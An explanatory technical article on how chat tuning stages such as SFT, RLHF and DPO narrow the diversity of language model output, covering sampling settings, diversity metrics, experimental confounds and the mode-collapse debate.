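# Effects of RLHF and chat tuning on the diversity and rare-word range of language model output

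## What are base models and chat models?

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers build today's assistants in two steps. In the first, pretraining, they fit the network to a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, such as a recipe, a court judgment or a forum argument. The second step, chat tuning, covers everything after pretraining and turns the base model into a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions. Chat models are far easier to use, but they tend to write less varied text than their base models. Researchers disagree about how much less, in which respects, and why.

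In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and had it finish the sentence 100 times. The completions compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. They then trained the same model on just under a thousand example answers, enough to make it respond to requests, and asked it 100 times to write a metaphor about time. It compared time to a river in 48 of its answers. One of the training examples had compared time to a sandwich, but the trained model did not pick up that metaphor.

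This training is much smaller in scale than a commercial chat model's. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the original sentence, the base model, before this training, wrote "river" in 87 of 100 completions. So "river" was already the base model's most common completion when the text sounded like an assistant's. Chat tuning may delete "rubber band" and "worm", or it may keep them and make "river" the default. The same uncertainty applies to uncommon words, styles of writing, opinions and facts.

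### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce; Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give a size of 32,000 for Meta's early LLaMa models. At each step the model computes a probability for every token on the list, a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model starts again from the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

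P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes at each step make a large difference to the whole sentence. If the most likely token has probability 0.8 at each of 20 steps, the most likely 20-token sentence comes up about 1% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.95 makes the same sentence come up about 36% of the time.

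Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in its training text. The model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text, including those of unusual continuations. Because the text is varied, a good base model's output is varied too.

The person running the model can adjust the token probabilities before each draw. The most common control is temperature, written τ. The program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Values below 1 shift probability toward the likely tokens, values above 1 shift it toward the unlikely ones, and τ = 1 changes nothing. Filters instead remove some tokens and redistribute their probability among the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p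 keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists the most likely next tokens after a line of fantasy fiction that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". The two temperature columns below are taken from the paper, in per cent. The filter columns show the result of applying each rule to the first temperature column.

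| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3 | 11.9 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 88.1 |
| lasted | 9.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| between | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 | – |
| left | 4.5 | 4.8 | – | 5.0 | – |
| would | 3.2 | 4.3 | – | – | – |
| seemed | 0.5 | 2.3 | – | – | – |
| all others | 5.8 | 65.3 | – | – | – |

At temperature 3, the combined probability of the thousands of tokens in the last row rises from 5.8% to 65.3%, which is why sampling at very high temperatures produces nonsense. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "was" would be about 97%. Min-p here removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. The top token has 70.3%, so the cutoff is 7.03% and only two tokens remain. If the top token had 20%, the cutoff would be 2%.

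These settings matter for any claim about rare words because an uncommon word will often be in that last row, and top-p at 0.9 removes it from this position whether or not chat tuning affected it. Fortier and colleagues sampled their metaphors at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, a common choice, so their counts excluded the least likely tail of both models' distributions.

Raising the temperature also has limits. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks like this, the model's top answer was more than a million times as probable as the runner-up. Jang and colleagues calculate that getting a 70/30 split from such odds would require a temperature near 17, but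 OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base and chat models on random numbers, rock-paper-scissors and creative writing. They found that the base models were consistently less predictable, while the chat models favored the number 7.

### The stages of chat tuning

A base model given the question "How do I descale a kettle?" may well continue with three more questions about kettles, since a forum page might do the same. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards probable text while the user wants a helpful answer.

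Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model on those answers with the same next-token method as before. The model learns to imitate the example answers, so if they all come from one or two sources, it learns to imitate those sources.

Imitation only works where someone can supply the right example. Most people can say which of two replies is funnier, even though nobody can write a formula for a funny reply. Preference training uses such judgements. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. They train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would pick. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning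 algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, since it learns from a limited number of comparisons and can misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. A language model trained only to maximize the score can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty is multiplied by a weight, β, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point and a β of zero removes the penalty.

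Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. It too measures the change against the starting model, with a weight β.

A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), bases the reward on an automatic check instead of opinion. A program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

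Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of a whole pipeline because the institute published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two main lines of chat models built on them. The Think line reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Instruct, these stages use about 2.15 million prompts, 260,000 preference pairs and 172,000 prompts, respectively. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had already been trained on about 2.3 million examples, so comparing the Olmo 3 base model with Instruct after SFT shows the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

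Olmo 3's training also departs from the simple sequence in other ways. Its preferences came from language models, not human raters. In many pairs, the preferred answer is from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one is from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The reinforcement-learning stage has no KL penalty. It uses programs to score maths and code, but for open-ended chat another language model scores each answer between 0 and 1. Strictly speaking, Olmo 3 therefore involves no RLHF, although people loosely apply that label to chat tuning as a whole. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately added instruction data and reasoning traces to a late phase of pretraining, so even the base model has had some exposure to chat. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3 8B, whose base version needed less prompting than the other models to settle on stock metaphors.

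The order of stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows a Swiss open model, Apertus 1.5 8B, through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. It also includes Olmo 3's RL-Zero variant, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A finding about "the DPO stage" in one model family therefore describes the effect of DPO on a model already shaped by that family's earlier stages.

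### Five kinds of range

"Narrower" can mean several things. The most studied is less variety in answers, which can be measured per input (how much repeated answers to one prompt differ) or across inputs (how much answers to different prompts differ from one another). Vocabulary is whether the model can and does use an uncommon word where it fits, such as "lien" in a letter about a debt or "scree" in a description of a hillside. Voice covers sentence length, formality, layout habits, and the sense that one person wrote everything. Concepts and viewpoints are the ideas and stances that turn up over many answers. For example, a model playing a thousand survey respondents might give a thousand people's opinions or keep repeating one person's. Narrowness can also apply to facts. A model asked repeatedly about a small town might mention its abbey, its shoe factory and a flood, or it might mention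 only the abbey every time.

One kind of diversity can shrink while another grows. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. On prompts for short stories, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while a score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model told much the same story in many different words. Some of the rise in the first score may come from the low temperature, at which base models often repeat themselves. The recommended temperature for this base model is 1.0, but Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 so that every checkpoint ran under the same conditions. The fall in the second score is harder to explain by temperature, since a low setting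 should have made the base model's stories more alike.

A count of different answers can mislead about facts in the same way. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B answered each of 200 questions ten times at temperature 1. The base version's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the chat version's into 3.58. But answers were grouped by shared pairs of neighbouring words, so ten phrasings of a single fact can count as ten different answers. The chat version clearly repeats its wording more, but this count can't show whether it also states fewer facts.

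Statistical spread also differs from range of viewpoints, as Karouzos and colleagues note about their own scores. A hundred very different essays may all oppose the same tax. A model that always returns the same paragraph, setting out four positions on the tax, has no variety across its answers but still covers several viewpoints.

### Why most of the evidence comes from open models

To find out what chat tuning changed, a researcher needs to compare a chat model with the base model it was built from. Companies that sell access to chat models rarely offer the base version. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) covers OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.5, but the closest it had to a base model for comparison was davinci-002, the last available model in its family without reinforcement learning. Any difference between davinci-002 and GPT-4.5 therefore reflects size, data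 and design as well as chat tuning.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve most of this problem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists 120 pairs in which one organisation released both the base and the chat version. But some chat models have no public base model, as Ettinger and colleagues point out for Qwen3 32B. Checkpoints from between the training stages, which researchers need to attribute an effect to SFT or DPO in particular, are even rarer, so many studies use the same few model families, especially Olmo.

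Even when both versions are available, comparing them can be unfair because they often receive different prompts. A chat model is trained to respond to a request, while a base model continues a text, and its output depends heavily on how the prompt is written. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers to a decision task when the prompt ended in a structured pattern, but less than 10% when it ended in looser wording. Fortier and colleagues left the base model out of their stage-by-stage comparison for this reason and tested it separately. Outsiders can measure how varied the answers of the large commercial chat models are, but they have no access to the base versions for comparison.

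## How is the variety of a model's output measured?

To measure variety, researchers sample several answers to each of many prompts and compute how much the answers differ. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set out a version of this procedure that later studies have reused. They gave a model N = 500 texts to summarise and drew K = 16 summaries of each at temperature 1. Write O₁ for the 16 answers to the first prompt, O₂ for the answers to the second, and so on, and let D be any formula that turns a set of texts into one number. Then:

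per-input diversity = [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O_N)] / N

across-input diversity = D(first answer in O₁, first answer in O₂, …, first answer in O_N)

A model's per-input and across-input diversity can differ. A model that writes one fixed poem for each subject has no per-input diversity, though its poems may vary greatly across subjects. If a model instead picks at random from ten stock stories, whatever the prompt, it has some per-input diversity but produces only ten different stories across 500 prompts. Across-input scores are usually higher because the prompts differ. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) measured only across-input diversity in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* because they wanted to describe a model's general language habits, not its range on one request.

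The harder choice is D.

### Scores based on words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the old stone bridge" contains three 2-grams. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. It equals 1 if no n-gram repeats. Researchers often average it over n from 1 to 5.

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. The expectation-adjusted version (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected in a random text of the same length. A text of C items drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V items contains, on average, V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C] different items. For example, a 100-word text with 80 different words has a distinct-1 of 0.80, and a 500-word text with 330 different words has a distinct-1 of 0.66. If V is 1,000, random texts of those lengths would contain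 about 95 and 394 different words on average, so both texts have an EAD of 0.84. The correction is approximate, since real words don't all occur equally often.

Self-BLEU is adapted from BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Self-BLEU compares a model's answers with one another in the same way, so a high score means low diversity.

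All of these scores rise when the same meaning is put in different words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of someone who arrives late to a film and asks what they missed. "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" have almost no words in common, so distinct-n is high, but they all give the same answer. The scores also don't measure how common the words are, so a study of rare words needs a separate count against a reference vocabulary. Guo and colleagues add a score for grammar, which they calculate by parsing each sentence into a tree of parts of speech and averaging the distance between trees.

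### Scores based on meaning

The most widely used semantic score relies on embeddings. A second neural network converts each answer into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 for identical texts and around 0 for unrelated ones. The diversity of a set is the average distance over all pairs:

D = average over pairs of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

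Sixteen answers give 120 pairs. Values from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers use different embedding networks and sometimes different scales. For example, Guo and colleagues halve the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Answers to the same prompt also share a subject, which keeps the distances low. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 18 chat models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Two answers from one model to one prompt were 0.10 apart on average, while answers paired at random across all prompts and models were 0.90 apart. A per-input distance of 0.10 can therefore reflect anything from trivial rewording to real differences within one topic.

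Embeddings can also place sentences with opposite meanings close together, such as "the tax will help small firms" and "the tax will hurt small firms", because they share a topic. Natural language inference (NLI) diversity addresses this with a classifier that takes pairs of sentences from different answers and decides whether one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

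Mistakes also produce contradictions. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Olmo 3 Think model from reasoning before it answered school maths problems, its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 and its embedding distance stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 18%, and they concluded that the model was producing varied wrong answers rather than different solutions. On contested topics, they could not tell whether contradictions came from a range of views or from incoherence.

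The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. It starts from a K × K table of similarities between answers, usually the cosines of their embeddings. Dividing the table by K and computing its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_K, gives K numbers that sum to 1. If the answers fall into groups of identical texts and the groups are unrelated, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply each group's share of the answers. The score is

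Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

It runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to K, when all are unrelated. Four small cases show how it differs from the average distance.

| Four answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Four unrelated | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Four different, every pair with similarity 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.93 |

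Four answers make six pairs. In the first row, three pairs have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the mean is 0.5. The groups hold ¾ and ¼ of the answers, which gives a Vendi score of exp(0.562), or about 1.75. The last row has the same mean distance but a much higher Vendi score, because no answer repeats another. A mean distance of 0.5 can describe a model that gives the same answer most of the time or one that gives a slightly different answer each time. The Vendi score separates these cases, but errors in the embeddings also affect it. Its maximum is K, the number of samples, so scores from 10 and 16 samples are not comparable.

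### Entropy

The scores so far need finished answers. Token entropy instead uses the probabilities that the model computes at each step:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Token entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the vocabulary, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.08 bits. Token entropy has no sampling noise, but computing it requires the model's probabilities. It also ignores meaning, so a choice between "big" and "large" adds as much entropy as a choice between "yes" and "no" with the same probabilities.

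Researchers can apply the same formula to the content of finished answers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) collected 1,024 answers to requests such as "recommend a book", had GPT-4o extract the title, place or topic from each, and computed the entropy of the resulting labels. The paper's formula divides by the largest possible entropy, so scores should not exceed 1. The reported scores reach 4.8, so Yun and colleagues evidently did not apply that division throughout. Their scores are usable for comparisons within a task, but not as absolute values.

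### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts functionally distinct answers, because a second answer can differ from the first in wording or embeddings without being useful to someone who asked for, say, another gift idea. Two answers are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

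Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. To score a model, they draw ten answers to a prompt at temperature 1 and sort them into groups one by one. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none matches. The score, distinct₁₀, is the final number of groups.

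On the benchmark's 1,100 prompts, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest of the 20 models, had the highest average, 6.74. All 20 were chat models from 2024 and early 2025, so these averages measure how repetitive such models were but not how much of the repetition came from chat tuning.

The count for any single prompt is rough because the classifier makes errors. The paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another. The count also doesn't reflect how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Nine copies of one answer plus one different answer give a count of 2, and so do five copies of each, but the Vendi scores are 1.38 and 2.

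A second score adds quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p = 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model. Ten copies of a perfect answer score 2.24. If the second answer is instead a different perfect answer, the total rises to 4.03. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 2.81 despite its many distinct answers. Gemma 2 2B, with 5.66 distinct answers, had the highest utility at 4.63.

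For a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered 100 prompts, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that the paper prints. But this compares one model with a group of people. Zhang and colleagues point out that any one of those people would probably name the same car every time, and they leave open whether a model should resemble a single person or a group.

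### Do the scores match human judgement?

Tevet and Berant tested the automatic scores on sets of answers whose variety they controlled. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one and reworded it five times. This produced 100 varied sets and 100 reworded sets for each of three tasks. Other workers rated how diverse the sets were. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the type of set. Because there are only two types, a score that separated them perfectly would typically have a correlation of only about 0.87.

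| Score | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than word counts and came close to the human raters on the replies. The order reversed when Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead. Distinct-n followed the temperature most closely, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the human ratings. Tevet and Berant took this as a sign that temperature mostly changes wording. A higher distinct-n at a higher temperature is therefore poor evidence of a wider range of ideas.

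Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant's work to support all three of their scores (distinct n-grams, embedding distance and NLI diversity). But Tevet and Berant did not test NLI diversity or the Vendi score. They also used single-sentence responses, and today's chat models often give much longer answers.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well embedding similarity matches human judgment. Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, with three annotators rating each pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with judged similarity of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding network raised this to 0.61, and even BLEU, which compares only wording, reached 0.54. For similarity of form (how the answers were written and laid out), the correlation with embedding similarity was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from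 zero. For example, annotators cared about whether both answers used lists, which the embeddings hardly reflected.

Ninety pairs are too few to rank the scores with confidence, and rating pairs is not the same as rating the diversity of a set. Still, the result fits the low distances between answers to one prompt. In long answers, the shared topic can dominate the embedding, so that differences in what the answers say have little effect. Embedding distance alone may miss these differences, while distinct-n alone may count rewording as new content. Reporting one score of each kind and reading some of the answers is a better basis for a conclusion.

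### Length, temperature and incoherent text

A good diversity score can still give a misleading comparison of base and chat models, most simply because their answers differ in length. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers and that most diversity scores depend on length. Their main results come from summaries. On general instructions, where answers were long, they found no meaningful differences in diversity between models, which they suspected was because their scores were designed for short texts.

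Tasks with a natural limit on length, such as summarising, reduce the problem. EAD corrects word-based scores for length. Guo and colleagues instead draw 40,000 n-grams from every model's output before counting the distinct ones. Cutting all answers to the same number of words works for any score, but it removes the endings of longer answers.

Researchers need to compare the base and tuned models both at the same temperature and at each model's recommended setting. Using the same temperature isolates the change in the models' probabilities, but that temperature may suit only one of them, as in the study by Karouzos and colleagues. The recommended settings show what users get, but mix the effect of training with the effect of sampling. The best control is to repeat the same-temperature comparison at several temperatures. If the base model is more varied at all of them, the choice of temperature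 doesn't explain the gap.

The nonsense that appears at high temperatures also raises diversity scores. One of Tevet and Berant's test models had to finish a story about a man who wakes to a fire next door and calls the authorities. At temperature 0.25, it wrote "It was a fire" in four of five endings. At 1.1, one ending was "It turned out to be a mechanic," which raises the diversity score without being a better idea for the story. Guo and colleagues note that even an untrained network, which produces random tokens, can have high lexical diversity. This problem especially affects base models because they can drift away from the task.

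One control is to remove invalid answers before scoring. Qiu and colleagues discarded irrelevant and incomplete answers and kept only prompts for which every model still had at least 30 valid ones, which left 279 of their 300 prompts. Other studies weight answers by quality, as NoveltyBench does, or score only the correct ones. But if the judge favors conventional answers, it will discard good unusual ones, and the base model will look less varied than it is. A study should therefore report diversity before and after filtering, and how many answers were removed from each model.

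### Prompts and the chat template

Qiu and colleagues put three worked examples before each request to get usable answers from base models. Such examples can make the answers more like them in length, style and subject, so Qiu and colleagues used the base models only as a reference point and drew their conclusions from comparisons among later checkpoints.

The cleanest alternative is a task that both models can do from the same text. In one task used by Guo and colleagues, a model receives 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, with no instruction, and writes the next 128. If a base model needs examples, researchers can repeat the test with several sets to see how much the score depends on which examples they use.

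It is hard to compare base and chat models on identical text because chat models normally receive their input inside a chat template, which is fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's answer should start. Chat tuning uses this template on every example. If a base model is tested without the template and a chat model with it, the two differ in both their weights and their prompts.

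Yun and colleagues measured the effect of the chat template alone. They ran five chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, with the full template and with only the bare instruction, sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 in both cases. The bare instruction gave more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it doubled the mean embedding distance between endings to the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had gone through SFT but not preference training, showed the same effect on eight of the nine tasks, so preference training is not necessary for the effect.

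The form of a conversation matters more than the exact markers. In a smaller test, Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless strings in one prompt and with only the plain words "user" and "assistant" in another. Both prompts still gave less diverse answers than the bare instruction. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment, in which a cheerful, assistant-like opening was enough to narrow a base model's output. With the template, token entropy was lower from early in the answer, and raising the temperature added less diversity than it did without it.

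Removing the template also made the answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on templated examples, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, the model's accuracy on school maths problems dropped from 39% to 24%, and its success at following checkable instructions dropped from 31% to 16%. The diversity scores included every answer, so some of the added variety probably came from answers that failed the task.

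A second version of that model weakens this objection. Yun and colleagues trained it on instructions without any template and tested it the same way. It was more diverse than the templated model on eight of nine tasks and slightly better on both the maths problems and the checkable instructions. But its answers to the same factual question had a mean embedding distance of 0.72. Correct answers should be much more alike than that, so at least some of this diversity looks like error.

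Researchers can control for the template by testing the chat model with and without it and reporting both results. Any difference from the base model that remains without the template comes from the weights. Yun and colleagues did not measure the diversity of base models, so their results don't show how much of the usual gap between base and chat models comes from the template.

### The choice of baseline

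Some studies of how "alignment" or RLHF affects diversity never test a base model. Kirk and colleagues, for example, compared RLHF models with the SFT models they started from. That is the right comparison for isolating the effect of RLHF, but it leaves out any change in diversity that SFT had already caused.

Leaving out the base model can hide the entire loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that, averaged over 15 tasks, the Olmo 3 Think model had 38% of its base model's embedding diversity after SFT and the same 38% at the end of training. A comparison with only the SFT checkpoint would therefore show no loss and miss the 62% lost during SFT. The remedy is to run the same protocol on the base model and every available later checkpoint, and to name the baseline whenever reporting a percentage loss.

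## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage?

The dispute over which training stage narrows a model's output began in 2022 with text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could follow instructions. Kirk and colleagues credit the pseudonymous researcher janus with the idea that RLHF causes mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. The researcher noticed that text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies to odd questions such as "Are bugs real?", typically that there was no one answer. The model gave many of the words in these replies a probability above 99%. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, gave many different replies. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

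janus compared the stock replies to attractors, the states to which a physical system returns after a disturbance. Changing a few words in the middle of a reply often made no difference to how it ended. Raising the temperature to 1.4 had little effect, and at 1.9 the text broke down into nonsense before it escaped the stock reply. The effect was weaker than the first examples suggested, however. When another user repeated the question about bugs, the evasive reply came up about 36% of the time, and most of the other replies said that bugs are real.

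janus blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to the company's documentation, text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. janus published a correction. davinci was also probably the wrong baseline, since text-davinci-002 descended from a later base model, code-davinci-002.

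Other researchers then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. Over a handful of prompts asking for a random number, they saw no consistent difference in entropy between the base, SFT and RLHF models. They saw no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from SFT, because RLHF usually includes a KL penalty and SFT usually doesn't. They later added one piece of evidence against their position from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where the RLHF version assigned higher probabilities to its answers to test questions than the base model did.

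Both sides relied on a few prompts and on models whose training OpenAI had described only in outline. They also measured different things. janus mostly compared whole replies, while the later test measured uncertainty about a single token, the number itself. A model can be uncertain about every word and still produce replies that end the same way. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recalled that a model his team had trained too hard to write positive text ended every story by describing a wedding party. The text before the wedding could differ each time, so token entropy might have looked normal.

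### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Meta's LLaMa 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. They then ran RLHF on the SFT model with a KL weight β of 0.05. They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the language model, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model's preferences from the effect of reinforcement learning.

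The RLHF model's repeated summaries of one post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both word sequences and embeddings. Its summaries of different posts were also less varied, but only slightly. Best-of-16 had about the same across-input diversity as the SFT model, or more, so the reward model's scores alone don't explain the across-input drop. Kirk and colleagues interpreted this drop as a weak form of the mode collapse that janus had described, in which a model tends toward one style whatever the prompt. They saw the same trends in five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models.

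NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully between the models. The RLHF summaries were more alike in wording and embeddings, but they contradicted one another about as often as the SFT summaries did. This is not surprising for summaries of a single post, since accurate summaries shouldn't contradict one another much.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty coefficient β, both quality and per-input diversity fell. The drop in quality was expected, but a larger β should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. This result somewhat weakens the argument that the KL penalty protects RLHF models from collapse.

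The training data may also help explain why the RLHF and SFT models were about equally diverse on general instructions. The SFT model for summaries learned from summaries by Reddit users, whereas the one for instructions learned from the answers of a single model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. An SFT model that imitates an RLHF model may have little variety left for further RLHF to remove.

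Because the baseline was the SFT model, these results can't show which of the two stages removes more variety.

### Uncertainty about words and variety of answers

O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, tuned a series of models under controlled conditions. At each stage, they measured token-level diversity (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and output-level diversity (how much finished answers differ). They found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

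Token entropy and the range of stories a model produces can change by very different amounts. Suppose a story contains 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit, and the model picks each with probability 0.5. Those choices add up to 20 bits of entropy and about a million possible texts, all with the same plot. A training stage that removes them lowers token entropy a great deal but barely affects the range of stories. Now suppose the model picks evenly between two opening words, and the opening word determines the rest of the text. The entropy is only one bit, but the two stories may have nothing in common, so a training stage that fixes the opening word removes little entropy but may eliminate a completely different story.

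Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared both kinds of diversity in the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 at temperature 1. In the first experiment, the models invented customers who reviewed a coffee machine connected to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, and had only six of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The base model's customers came from many more countries and covered all 16 types. Nearly all the chat model's customers loved the machine, while the base model's reviews ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, with sentiment scores from −0.75 to +0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

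In the second experiment, both models continued the words "Grace Hopper was", the start of a sentence about the American computer scientist. Neither model received a chat template, so a template can't explain the difference in their output. The base model's continuations varied widely, while the chat model's fell into four groups. Mohammadi found these groups on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. But the chat model's texts were also more alike by a separate measure based on shared words.

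Mohammadi then tested for attractors by cutting off one of the chat model's biographies of Hopper after the first sentence and adding "She was not". The chat model continued with some improbable words about her age at death and then returned to its usual biography. Mohammadi did not find similar attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. This supports janus's view that chat tuning does more than lower a model's effective temperature, although the paper gives only one example of a return to the attractor.

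In the third experiment, the models continued a sentence about a startup's chief executive for up to 64 tokens, and the chat model had lower token entropy than the base model. Mohammadi calculated entropy from only the five most likely tokens at each step. Base models usually give more probability to the tokens this leaves out, so the full difference was probably larger. He concluded that a model with such low token entropy can't produce answers with varied meanings. This doesn't follow, because one uncertain choice near the beginning can be enough to vary the meaning, as the two-story example above shows.

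Mohammadi attributes all these differences to RLHF. But Meta trained the chat model with both SFT and RLHF, so comparing it with the base model can't show which was responsible.

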